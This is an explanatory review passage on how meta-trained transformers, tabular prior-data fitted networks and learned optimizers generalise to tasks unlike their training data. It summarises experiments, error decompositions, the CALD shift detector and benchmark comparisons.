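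When a function used about four inputs, the predictions fell between those of the two specialised transformers. This suggested that the transformer might combine the kinds of function it knew. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this idea on functions of a single input, with training tasks that were either straight lines or cosine waves. The transformer could fit a line or a wave, but its predictions for a weighted sum of the two were reasonable only when one part dominated, and became erratic when both contributed substantially.

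A similar limit appeared within a single kind of function. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 in a billion training functions would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformer handled fairly uncommon frequencies well but failed as they became so rare that they were practically absent from training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that a small change to the training tasks can largely remove the difficulty with sums. Both of their transformers trained on sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, each multiplied by a random number. One also trained on sums of sin x and sin 2x, and the other on sin 3x, so that each trained on five kinds of function. The table shows the transformers' squared errors after 30 to 39 examples.

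| Test functions | Trained on single waves | Trained on single waves and one kind of sum |
|---|---|---|
| Single waves | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| Sums, average | 0.049 | 0.0015 |
| Sum of all four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 |

Training with one kind of wave sum cut the average error on sums by a factor of about 30, and most of the test sums were of kinds that were not in the training data. Both transformers had tiny errors on single waves, but the one that could not add waves had the smaller error, so a test on single waves alone would have favoured it.

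### Tasks within the span of the training tasks

These experiments measured where transformers fail but did not explain the failures mathematically. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation for linear functions and a much simplified, single-layer transformer. In their model, each group of training tasks varies in only a few directions. For example, one group might use inputs 1 to 5 and another inputs 6 to 10.

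They proved that the trained model can also learn tasks that mix the two groups, even if no training task did. With enough examples, the only remaining error is the noise. More generally, the model can learn any task whose weights are a linear combination of the training tasks' weights, which means any task in their span. For tasks that tilt out of the span by an angle θ, an extra error of q·sin²θ remains however long the prompt is, where q is the number of directions in the span. With ten directions and a tilt of 30°, the extra error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, a quarter of the error from always answering zero. At 90°, the model does no better than always answering zero. Experiments with a full transformer of the type used in the earlier studies agreed with both results.

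However, transformers can fail even on tasks that lie in the span of their training tasks. A cap of 15° contains tasks that together span all ten directions, yet transformers trained on it fail on the rest of the sphere. Transformers trained on lines and waves can also fail on the sum of the two, although it is a combination of training functions. The simplified model has one fixed rule for all tasks, so after training on both groups, its rule also covers mixtures. A full transformer can learn separate rules and switch between them, which may be why it can fail on combinations that the theory seems to allow.

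Kwon and colleagues also explain why varied training tasks can speed up learning. When transformers learn to use their prompts, the training error often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. In the simplified model, directions that several groups share receive a stronger training signal, so the model learns them first and then quickly learns the rest. This speedup disappears if the groups share no directions.

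### General learning that later disappears

A transformer can also learn a general method and then lose it. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) studied this in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* using artificial documents. Each document's topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the words in a small vocabulary, and every word is drawn at random from those probabilities. The transformer has to predict the next word.

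The general method is to count. After t words, with a vocabulary of K words, the best estimate for a word in a document on an unfamiliar topic is

(number of times the word has appeared + 1) / (t + K)

If the vocabulary has four words and one of them accounts for five of a document's first eight words, its estimated probability is 6/12, or one half. The specialised method instead learns the probabilities for all the training topics, identifies the document's topic, and predicts from that topic's probabilities. It predicts better than the counting method on training topics but worse on new ones.

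The amount of data the general method needs depends on the vocabulary and the length of the documents, but not on the number of topics. The specialised method becomes available only when there are more training words than topic probabilities (the number of topics times the vocabulary size). With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, this threshold is 16,384 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. If there are enough topics, the general method therefore appears first, and adding more topics makes it last longer.

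One-layer transformers followed this pattern closely. Their error on new topics fell at first, then rose again once the training data exceeded the predicted amount, while their error on training topics kept falling. In one experiment with only 32 topics, the transformer ended up worse on new topics than if it had given every word the same probability. A developer who tracked only the error on training topics would see steady progress and keep training.

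Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this loss is inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the model's parameters or its training. This seems to conflict with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above their threshold, more training strengthens the general method. Their small transformer showed no sign of specialising even after about a billion prompts. But it may have been too small to store thousands of functions precisely, which would be the kind of limit Cagnetta and Christensen allow for. Raventós and colleagues also found that enlarging the transformer raised the threshold, which fits this explanation. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because one study involves predicting numbers and the other counting words.

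### What this means for large language models

The transformers in these experiments are tiny. The one Yadlowsky and colleagues used had 9.5 million parameters, received exact numbers and answered in a single step, whereas large language models train on text and many write long chains of reasoning before they answer. It is also unclear what counts as a single task in ordinary text, or how to measure the variety of tasks in it, so a threshold of 16,384 functions or 120° has no direct equivalent there. When Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to make their experiment more like language modelling by dividing the numbers into discrete tokens, the model failed to learn.

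Some experiments with language models gave results similar to those with small transformers. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3 further on waves and found that it, too, had trouble with sums of waves unless its training included some. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a made-up rule that assigned words to ten labels. The model was right about 10% of the time, which is chance, but did much better when the same word and its label had already appeared in the prompt. The task was learnable, since a small transformer trained on it did well. However, Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and answered without first working through the problem.

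Current frontier models do far better on at least one test of unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model has to explore each game, work out how it behaves, decide what to aim for and plan its moves. R&D World reports that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, although people could solve all the games. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* for November list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models still scored far lower, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

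Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on how much of its own play a model can remember. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that two changes to the test software, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning, tripled GPT-5.6's scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, according to R&D World. In these games, a model's record of its earlier moves serves as a support set, so losing part of it leaves the model less to learn from.

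The results show that the best models can now work out the rules of games they have to explore for themselves, a much richer task than fitting a line or a wave. But they don't measure how far those games are from the models' training tasks. In the function experiments, researchers could measure that distance in degrees. To measure it for a frontier model, they would need to know what it trained on, including whether it had practised on similar games after the benchmark appeared.

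## Tabular models trained on synthetic data

Like the transformers in the function experiments, prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) train on artificial tasks, which are tables that a computer program generates. But people also apply the trained PFNs to real tables, such as hospital records and loan applications.

### From artificial tables to real ones

Building and using a PFN takes three steps:

1. The designers write a program that generates random tables.
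2. A transformer receives a generated table in which some rows have no label, and predicts the missing labels from the other rows. Training reduces its errors over millions of such tables.
3. A user gives the trained transformer a real table with some labelled and some unlabelled rows. It predicts the missing labels in one pass.

Each table is a task, its labelled rows are the support set, and the rows to predict are the query set. A PFN is therefore a meta-learner that adapts by in-context learning.

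Most generators use structural causal models, which are networks of variables that affect one another. In a real table about loans, for example, income might affect the credit limit, and both might affect whether the borrower defaults. To make a synthetic table, the program draws a random graph of variables and a random function for each one, which computes its value from the variables that point to it, plus some noise. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the label. For each row, the program draws new noise and recomputes the variables.

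The generator serves as a prior because it makes some data-generating processes more common than others. If φ is one such process and D is the support set, the ideal prediction for a new row x is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

The ideal prediction is the average of the predictions that all possible processes would give for the new row, weighted by each process's probability given the labelled rows. Suppose only two processes are possible. One gives a borrower a 90% chance of default and the other 20%, and the labelled rows make the first process 75% probable. The prediction is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. The network never calculates this average explicitly, but training pushes its answers towards it because no other answers have a lower average loss on tables from the generator.

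The best-known PFNs are TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, and TabICL, which Jingang Qu and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) stated that methods built on decision trees had consistently beaten neural networks on tabular data. But *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes TabPFN and TabICL as the current frontier, ahead of those tree methods.

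In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues report that TabICLv2, the 2026 version of TabICL, has an Elo rating of 1575 for classification on TabArena, a benchmark of real tables. A method's Elo rating depends on how often it beats its rivals. They also trained eight models of the same size for about a quarter as many steps, and these scored between 1460 and 1514.

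At least 30 of TabArena's 38 classification tables use random splits, so a high rating there is little guide to accuracy under support-query shift.

### Three sources of error

In October 2026, Hülskamp and colleagues split the error of a PFN in use into three kinds:

- Context error comes from having only a limited number of labelled rows. Even the ideal prediction has this error.
- Amortisation error is the difference between the network's answers and the ideal prediction for its generator. The name refers to doing the expensive calculation once, in training, so that each later use is cheap.
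- Prior error arises because real tables differ from generated ones.

Prior error has three parts of its own. Coverage error is the gap between the real process and the closest process that the generator can produce. Transport error is positive if real tables tend to be of kinds that the network handles badly, and negative if it handles them well. The off-support term compares the network with that closest process on tasks the generator could never produce. It can be negative too, because networks sometimes generalise beyond their training tasks, as Goddard and colleagues' transformers did with wide caps. If λ is the share of real tasks that the generator could produce, then

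excess loss = coverage + λ · (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) · off-support

where excess loss means the loss beyond that of a predictor that knows the true process.

In a model whose only unknown is a slope, a wrong prior can bias the ideal prediction, but the bias shrinks as observations accumulate. Suppose the designers assume that slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but the true slope is 10. Each observation, taken at x = 1, equals the slope plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal estimate under this prior is the sum of the n observations divided by n + 1, as if the data included one extra observation of zero. Its expected value is 10n/(n + 1), which is 8 after 4 observations and 9.9 after 99.

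The estimate is also overconfident at first. After 4 observations, the calculated standard deviation is √(1/5), or about 0.45, so the true slope is about 4.5 standard deviations from the expected estimate. After 99 observations, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the true slope is one standard deviation away.

The error shrinks with more data because the prior gives slopes near 10 a tiny but nonzero probability. A prior that excludes the true task, like the narrow caps on the sphere, can leave an error that no amount of data removes. But the calculation assumes the exact formula, and a network trained on draws from this prior could do much worse. Only about one in a billion of its training tasks would have a slope above 6, so it would have no training examples with a slope of 10.

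#### What the measurements cover

Hülskamp and colleagues measured only amortisation error directly. Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for the generators behind TabPFN and TabICL, so the researchers built simpler generators in which a small neural network with random weights produces the labels. In one version, the columns still came from TabICL's generator. They then approximated the ideal prediction with a slow sampling method, run 24 times per task.

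Versions of TabICL trained on these generators came very close to the reference with support sets of 4 to about 4,000 labelled rows. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the remaining error with 64 labelled rows, and for over 80% with 1,024 or more. Many of these inputs were near the boundary between classes.

The network's gap from the reference grew when the inputs were unusual for the generator. Multiplying the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 widened the gap at every support size from 64 rows upwards. With 4,096 rows, the gap was larger than the reference's own error from having limited data. Garg and colleagues' transformer also did badly when they tripled its inputs.

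Hülskamp and colleagues separately trained models on data from the full TabICL generator and compared their predictions. Where two models' predictions differ, at least one must differ from the ideal prediction. Among small models, disagreement fell quickly as the training data grew to about 10,000 tables, but more data beyond that reduced it only from 9.1% to 7.6% of predictions. Averaging the predictions of eight full-size models gave better results than the average single model on all 38 classification tables and all 13 regression tables in TabArena.

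The full-size models disagreed more on tables that were outside the generator's usual range or whose query rows came from a later period or another group. The median disagreement was 2.2% on 38 such tables and 1.0% on 30 ordinary ones. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but a finer measure, based on the predicted probabilities, was about four times as high on the unusual tables, a clearly significant difference. However, disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, and Hülskamp and colleagues write that how much prior error PFNs have on real tables "remains open".

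### Inputs as evidence about the rule

*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) showed in the same month that most PFNs do not learn exactly the formula above. The formula weights each process by its fit to the labelled rows alone, which is correct if the prior is separable, meaning that the distribution of the inputs gives no information about the rule linking inputs to labels. Causal generators usually break this condition because the same random graph produces both the inputs and the rule. The network then learns to use the query row as evidence about the process, so the weight p(φ | D) becomes p(φ | D, x).

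Suppose a table gives the beak and leg lengths of herons and coots, and each species clusters around its own centre. The support set has many herons but only two coots, so the position of the heron cluster is well known and the position of the coot cluster is uncertain. A new bird's measurements are far from both groups. A PFN trained on such tables will favour coot, because herons are rarely that far from other herons, while the coot cluster may extend further than two birds suggest. A method that weighted the processes by the labelled rows alone would favour coot less strongly.

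Kobialka and colleagues checked this by training TabICL on a generator simple enough for them to calculate the ideal predictions exactly, both with and without the query as evidence. With two labelled rows, TabICL's predictions closely followed the ideal ones that use the query. Yin and colleagues had found that networks may ignore the support set when a query gives away its task, but here the ideal prediction uses both the query and the labelled rows. Kobialka and colleagues also trained a model, SemiTabICL, to use additional unlabelled rows, and it was more accurate than a matched model without them.

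The two predictions usually move closer together as labelled rows accumulate, but another problem can remain if the generator cannot produce the real process. With enough rows, the weight shifts to the process that best fits the inputs and labels together. Suppose process A has a misfit of 0.5 on the inputs and 0 on the labels, while process B has 0.1 and 0.3. The weight shifts to B because its total misfit is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for A, even though A predicts the labels perfectly. With a separable prior, the model would still reach the best available label predictions. Kobialka and colleagues proved that without separability the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large, but their proof doesn't show how large it is for TabPFN or TabICL on real tables.

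Separability also matters for explaining predictions. In one example, each task has its own fixed probability of class 1, whatever the inputs, but tasks with a high probability tend to have larger values in two columns. SHAP, a common method for measuring how much each column contributes to a prediction, assigns importance to these two columns because they help identify the task. A user could easily take this to mean that changing a value would change the label, which is false in every task.

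### When the query rows come from another source

The usual generators draw the support rows and query rows of each table from the same process, so they leave out support-query shift. In practice, query rows may come from a different hospital, a later year or, in field recordings, another instrument. Nguyen and colleagues studied 14 datasets with shifts of this kind. Seven were ordinary tables, and seven were collections of images or texts that pretrained networks had converted into columns of numbers.

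When the query rows differ from the support rows, a prior-data fitted network (PFN) can fail silently. It returns predictions as usual, and the drop in accuracy becomes visible only when someone checks the true labels, which may arrive months later or never. In a dataset of forest types, the support rows came from altitudes of 2,000 to 2,500 metres and the query rows from above 3,000 metres. TabPFN's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9%, well below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven types.

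But large changes in the inputs can also be harmless. Accuracy at predicting high income rose from 82.0% to 91.4% when the support set was census records of men and the query set was records of women. A monitor that reacted to every change in the inputs would raise many needless alarms. Nguyen and colleagues therefore counted a shift as harmful only if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, a margin they chose to allow for sampling error. By this standard, seven of the datasets had harmful shifts and seven had benign ones.

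#### How CALD works

CALD, short for Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement, is the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues propose. It needs a small set of labelled rows from the original source, called the anchor, but no labels for the new rows. It checks a batch of new rows in four steps:

1. Record the model's predictions for the batch.
2. Train the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 steps with two aims. It should predict the anchor's labels correctly and contradict the recorded predictions on the batch.
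3. Measure the loss on the anchor, then restore the original weights.
4. Compare this loss with those from 50 earlier runs on batches from the original source. Raise an alarm if it is below the lowest 5% of them.

A low anchor loss is the warning sign because it suggests that the network represents the new rows differently from the anchor. If the new rows resemble the anchor, any change that reverses the predictions on the batch also tends to spoil those on the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows lie in a different part of the network's internal representation, the decoder can change its answers there without much effect on the anchor, so the anchor loss falls further.

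The table shows how often CALD raised an alarm on eight of the datasets. The first four shifts are harmful and the last four benign, so a perfect monitor would score 100% on the first four and close to 0% on the rest.

| Dataset and shift | TabPFN accuracy, before and after | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types, higher altitude | 90.4%, then 6.9% | 100% | 100% |
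| Heart disease, US to Hungarian patients | 82.4%, then 66.8% | 71% | 71% |
| Bird photographs, unusual backgrounds | 98.8%, then 87.1% | 46% | 99% |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 95.3%, then 86.4% | 19% | 100% |
| Bank marketing calls, before and after the 2008 crash | 90.2%, then 85.9% | 98% | 100% |
| Credit default, university to graduate education | 84.7%, then 81.9% | 100% | 24% |
| Hospital readmission, emergency to planned admissions | 88.6%, then 90.9% | 92% | 100% |
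| Census income, men to women | 82.0%, then 91.4% | 0% | 0% |

CALD detected most harmful shifts with TabICL but also raised many needless alarms. It responds to where the new rows lie, but accuracy changes only if more or fewer rows fall where the model makes mistakes. CALD may therefore raise an alarm when many rows move from one area where the model is right to another, even though accuracy stays the same.

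CALD raised no alarm on the census data partly by luck. The anchor loss separated men from women perfectly, but it rose for women, and CALD only checks whether the loss falls. The loss also rose for most random seeds in two of CALD's other best results on benign shifts.

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detection methods. CALD with TabICL had the best overall balance. On average, it raised an alarm for 95% of batches from the seven harmful datasets and raised none for 57% of batches from the seven benign ones. With TabPFN, the figures were 77% and 47%. One of the simplest methods, which uses only the model's highest class probability, also caught 95% of harmful batches but raised no alarm for only 45% of benign ones. A drop in the model's confidence was therefore enough to reveal the failure in most harmful cases. On heart disease, ten of the 15 methods beat CALD.

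CALD also takes longer, at 8.4 seconds per batch with TabPFN and 2.8 with TabICL, compared with at most 0.67 for the other methods. On most datasets, 10 training steps worked nearly as well as 50.

#### What the proofs guarantee

CALD has a guaranteed limit on false alarms. If a batch comes from the original source, the probability of an alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

where α is the chosen alarm level and K is the number of calibration runs. With α = 0.05 and K = 50, the limit is about 7%. It doesn't cover benign shifts, where the source has changed but accuracy has not dropped much. It also requires all settings to be fixed in advance, whereas the results above used a learning rate that Nguyen and colleagues chose for each dataset with the help of known shifted data. A single fixed rate gave similar detection on average, and false alarms on unshifted batches stayed close to the limit.

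Nguyen and colleagues also prove a result about detection, which is that the anchor loss will be lower on average for shifted batches if ε < γ/B. γ measures how strongly the two training aims conflict on familiar batches, ε measures how much the internal representations of the anchor and the shifted rows overlap, and B is a constant that depends on the network and data. They acknowledge that this condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it. They also measured the conflict directly, and it was stronger on familiar batches than on shifted ones in nine of the ten. This supports their explanation of how CALD works, but the evidence that it can detect real shifts comes from the experiments.

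### Training on tables that drift

Another approach is to include shift in the generator. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which Helli and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on tables whose underlying causal model changes over time. A second causal model takes the time period as input and determines how strongly the variables in the first affect one another. Each row includes its time period, and the network learns to predict labels for periods later than those in the support set, so it can learn to continue a trend in the labelled rows.

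Helli and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets, eight artificial and ten real. On data from later periods, its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest earlier method. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.786 to 0.832. For two classes, this area is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

Nguyen and colleagues got a different result on their own datasets. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was on average 1.4 points less accurate than standard TabPFN on the shifted rows over 15 comparisons, which included the tissue images twice with different image features. Over the eight comparisons with harmful shifts, it was 2.2 points less accurate. The largest gaps were on objects in photographs and artworks, where it scored 64.0% and standard TabPFN scored 72.0%, and on a new version of a common photograph benchmark, where it scored 59.2% and standard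 TabPFN scored 67.0%.

The largest gain in accuracy on shifted rows was on forest types, from 6.9% to 10.6%. The gap in accuracy between original and shifted rows also shrank there, from 83.5 to 67.1 points, but mostly because accuracy on the original rows dropped from 90.4% to 77.7%. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless accuracy on the original rows stays about as high as before.

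The two studies tested mostly different kinds of shift. Most of Nguyen and colleagues' shifts were between places, groups or styles of image, and few resembled the gradual change over time that Drift-Resilient TabPFN trains on. The bank marketing data did change over time, but abruptly, and both models scored 85.9% after the change. Drift-Resilient TabPFN also builds on an early version of TabPFN, while the standard model in the comparison appears to be version 2.5, from 2025. That could explain part of the difference, including an average loss of one point on unshifted data.

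Nguyen and colleagues suggest a no-free-lunch explanation, in which a bias that helps with one family of shifts must reduce accuracy on another. The experiments fit this explanation, but they don't rule out a generator that covers both gradual drift and a change of hospital.

### Why some changes are invisible without labels

Sometimes the rule linking inputs to labels changes while the inputs look the same. After interest rates rise, for example, a bank's loan applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before but default more often. No monitor can detect such a change from the new inputs alone, because its results depend only on those inputs, the old labelled data and the model. If the new inputs have the same distribution as before, the monitor raises alarms exactly as often as if nothing had changed. A monitor that normally gives false alarms on 5% of batches will still flag 5%,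 even if accuracy has fallen from 90% to 10%.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN can anticipate a change in the rule if the labelled rows show its start. If the rule changes suddenly after the last labelled row, the model has no information about the change.

A few new labels can be enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a model is normally right 90% of the time, and someone checks 20 random predictions from each batch and raises an alarm if 14 or fewer are correct. This gives a false alarm in about 1% of batches and catches a fall to 60% accuracy about 87% of the time, whether or not the inputs have changed.

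## Learned optimizers and other learned update rules

A learned optimizer learns how to train networks from a set of tasks, each of which is a whole training run with its own network, dataset and loss. It is useful only if it works on new tasks, because meta-training already produces good solutions to the training tasks. The new tasks are usually also much larger, since meta-training on billion-parameter models would take too much compute.

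### The formula that a learned optimizer replaces

An ordinary gradient step, like those MAML uses for adaptation, subtracts α·g from a weight, where g is the weight's gradient and α is the step size. Adam, a standard optimizer for large networks, keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and subtracts α·m/√v. If the gradient stays at 2, both m and √v are 2, so the weight moves by α. It moves by the same amount if the gradient stays at 2,000. Adam can therefore work with gradients of very different sizes, but people still have to find a good α for each new problem, usually by trying several.

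A learned optimizer replaces this formula with a small neural network, U(g, m, v, …; ω), that outputs the change to the weight. All tasks share its parameters, ω. The same U computes the change for every weight, so it can train networks of any size. Meta-training uses the current U to train many networks, measures how low their losses get, and adjusts ω to reduce those losses.

### VeLO and its own test suite

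Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to build a learned optimizer for general use. A recurrent network runs once for each weight matrix and receives summary statistics of that matrix's weights and gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the parameters of a tiny network with four units per layer, which computes the change to each individual weight. Because there are far fewer matrices than weights, the recurrent network can be fairly large without slowing training much.

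Metz and colleagues generated thousands of training tasks by randomly choosing a type of network, a dataset, a loss and details such as depth and width. The networks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. They added variety with further random changes, such as lower numerical precision. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at about ten times the compute used for GPT-3.

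VeLO has no step size to tune, and the user specifies only the number of training steps. Metz and colleagues tested it on VeLOdrome, their own suite of 83 tasks that each take under an hour on one chip. They trained each network with VeLO for 10,000 steps, then counted how many steps Adam, with its step size tuned for that task, needed to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. However, Metz and colleagues describe these tasks as similar to the ones in meta-training, but more conventional in design.

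### Four workloads from another benchmark

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four larger workloads from the MLCommons benchmark: classifying ImageNet photographs, reconstructing MRI scans (FastMRI), predicting clicks on adverts (Criteo) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). Metz and colleagues had reported good results on an early version of this benchmark, but had compared VeLO only with Adam there. Rezk and colleagues compared it with Adam and four other standard optimizers, running all five with default settings.

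For each workload, they set a target based on the best typical result any optimizer had achieved after 75% of the allowed time. The table shows how many seconds Adam and VeLO took to reach it on the training data and on separate validation data. A dash means the optimizer did not reach the target in the allowed time.

| Workload | Adam, training | VeLO, training | Adam, validation | VeLO, validation |
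|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 3,746 | – | 7,644 | – |
| FastMRI | 5,817 | – | – | 5,728 |
| ImageNet | 48,341 | – | – | 62,587 |
| OGBG | 9,277 | 13,215 | – | 8,779 |

VeLO was meta-trained to achieve a low training loss, but it reached only one of the four training targets, while Adam reached all four. On validation data, VeLO reached three targets and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of these networks overfit, so an optimizer that is worse at reducing the training loss can do better on new data. VeLO also took up to about 40% longer per step, so it completed fewer steps in the time allowed.

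With a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed time, no optimizer won consistently. On OGBG, VeLO had the lowest training loss but the highest validation loss. On ImageNet, it had the lowest validation loss, although its training loss was more than twice Adam's.

Results also depended on the declared number of steps. When Rezk and colleagues declared 75% of the steps that would fit in the allowed time, VeLO reached the Criteo training target, which it had missed with the full number, but now missed the OGBG target because it reduced the loss quickly at first and settled on a poor solution. They conclude that VeLO does have a setting that needs tuning. Adam's default schedule also needs a total number of steps, and Rezk and colleagues had set that to about 75% of the budget, which may have given Adam an advantage over VeLO with the full number. However, VeLO reached only one training target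 with each setting.

Rezk and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the original ones because Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with too few optimizers on this benchmark, and because VeLOdrome resembled VeLO's training tasks more than MLCommons did. Few-shot image benchmarks have a similar problem. Rezk and colleagues did not measure the resemblance, so the second explanation is plausible but unproven. VeLO's training tasks also overlapped in kind with MLCommons, since they included networks of the same family as the ImageNet classifier and ImageNet pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. For the ImageNet workload, the main difference may have been size.

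### Four tasks with tiny images

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) used much less compute, training on four tasks for 24 GPU-hours. In each task, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units learns to classify 8-by-8-pixel images. The images show handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers or everyday objects.

Task augmentation added variety to the four tasks by rescaling the network's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. If the factor is 100, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 0.005, and the network multiplies it by 100 before use. The network still computes the same output, but the gradient for the stored value is 100 times larger. The optimizer therefore has to learn to train the same network from gradients and weights of many sizes.

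The researchers tested Celo on 17 tasks from VeLOdrome. For each task, they divided tuned Adam's best final loss by Celo's, so a score above 1 means Celo did better. They averaged the middle half of the results to limit the effect of outliers. Celo scored 1.20 with task augmentation and 1.07 without it. Augmentation also helped the four other learned optimizers they trained on the same tasks, including a smaller version of VeLO, which improved from 0.90 to about 1.00. But the test tasks were fairly small, and each run lasted 2,000 steps, no longer than the longest runs in meta-training.

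Celo2, published in February 2026, uses the same four image datasets and needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its training tasks. Training remained stable. They report that VeLO had failed to generalise to tasks beyond 600 million parameters.

They also trained an image classifier on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included this type of network and small ImageNet pictures. On Atari games, where an agent's own play produces noisy gradients, Celo2 did about as well as a tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights), while VeLO stopped improving early.

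### Normalising the output

One reason for this stability may be that Celo2 fixes the overall size of its updates. The small network proposes a change for each weight in a matrix, and Celo2 divides all of them by their root mean square. For a proposed update of (3, 4),

root mean square = √((3² + 4²)/2) = 3.54

so the normalised update is about (0.85, 1.13). If the proposal is (3000, 4000), the root mean square is about 3,536, and the result is again (0.85, 1.13). With a step size of 0.001, the two weights change by 0.00085 and 0.00113 in both cases.

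Without this step, an unfamiliar network could produce inputs that make the learned rule propose an update thousands of times too large, and a single such update can ruin a training run. The step leaves the rule in control of only the update's direction, meaning the signs and relative sizes of the changes. The rule can no longer make smaller updates near a solution, so something else has to reduce their size during training.

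The full version of Celo2 also orthogonalises its updates, a technique borrowed from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. This makes the update to a weight matrix about equally strong in all directions, so strengths of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another become roughly equal. AdamW updates some of the parameters, such as those that turn words into vectors, so Celo2 is partly hand-designed.

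Moudgil and colleagues tested a simpler version, without orthogonalisation or AdamW, on a language model of 30 million parameters. They removed one component at a time and retuned the step size each time.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| With task augmentation and output normalisation | 3.812 |
| No output normalisation | 3.961 |
| Output normalisation in use but not in meta-training | 3.992 |
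| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Adding normalisation only after meta-training did not help, so normalisation does more than limit large updates. The learned rule apparently has to be meta-trained with it. Removing task augmentation hurt performance about four times as much as removing normalisation.

### Tuning the step size

VeLO and the original Celo both set the step size automatically. With Celo2, the user chooses the step size, the schedule for reducing it and the amount of weight decay. Moudgil and colleagues believe this partly explains why Celo2 works at large scale, because the schedule Celo had learned did not carry over to large tasks. But the change also gives up one of the main attractions of learned optimizers, avoiding tuning. The best step size was 0.000464 for the model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002 for the one with 1.3 billion, about 23 times smaller.

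On language models, Celo2 was tuned over seven step sizes and three levels of weight decay. AdamW had a stronger search, based on values that earlier researchers had found with more compute. VeLO was not tuned, because it is meant to tune itself. The comparison with AdamW is therefore fair, but the one with VeLO partly measures the benefit of tuning.

Muon is the most informative comparison because one version of Celo2 differs from it only in the update that goes into the orthogonalisation step. Muon uses a running average of gradients, while Celo2 uses the output of its learned network. On a language model with 124 million parameters, this version of Celo2 reached a final loss of 3.35588 and Muon reached 3.35636. Standard Celo2, which lacks a scaling factor that the other two share, reached 3.36785. Moudgil and colleagues tried ten step sizes for Muon, but these were further apart than the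 seven for Celo2. Muon's loss was only 0.0005 higher than that of the closely matched version, so a finer search could reverse their order.

### Later results with little meta-training

In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (July 2026) improved Celo2's meta-training while keeping the same four image datasets. Ordinary meta-training starts every run from random weights, so it spends much of its time on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, often resumes from the lowest-loss point of an earlier run, where progress had stalled or the loss had begun to rise. It also imitates a hand-designed optimizer at first, then gradually stops. Meta-training took under seven GPU-hours.

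Celo2 with ELO beat tuned AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat standard Celo2, but Muon was best. Celo2 with ELO trained a vision transformer to 76.42% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.86% for standard Celo2 and 74.03% for AdamW. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

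Their choice of how often to resume earlier runs also shows how a small test can mislead. In a low-compute test with a small image classifier, resuming 10% of the time worked best. On the 124-million-parameter language model, resuming more often worked better, and they settled on 80%. They did most of this tuning with a different learned optimizer, but they used the same language model to choose the setting, so their result on that model is not a completely independent test.

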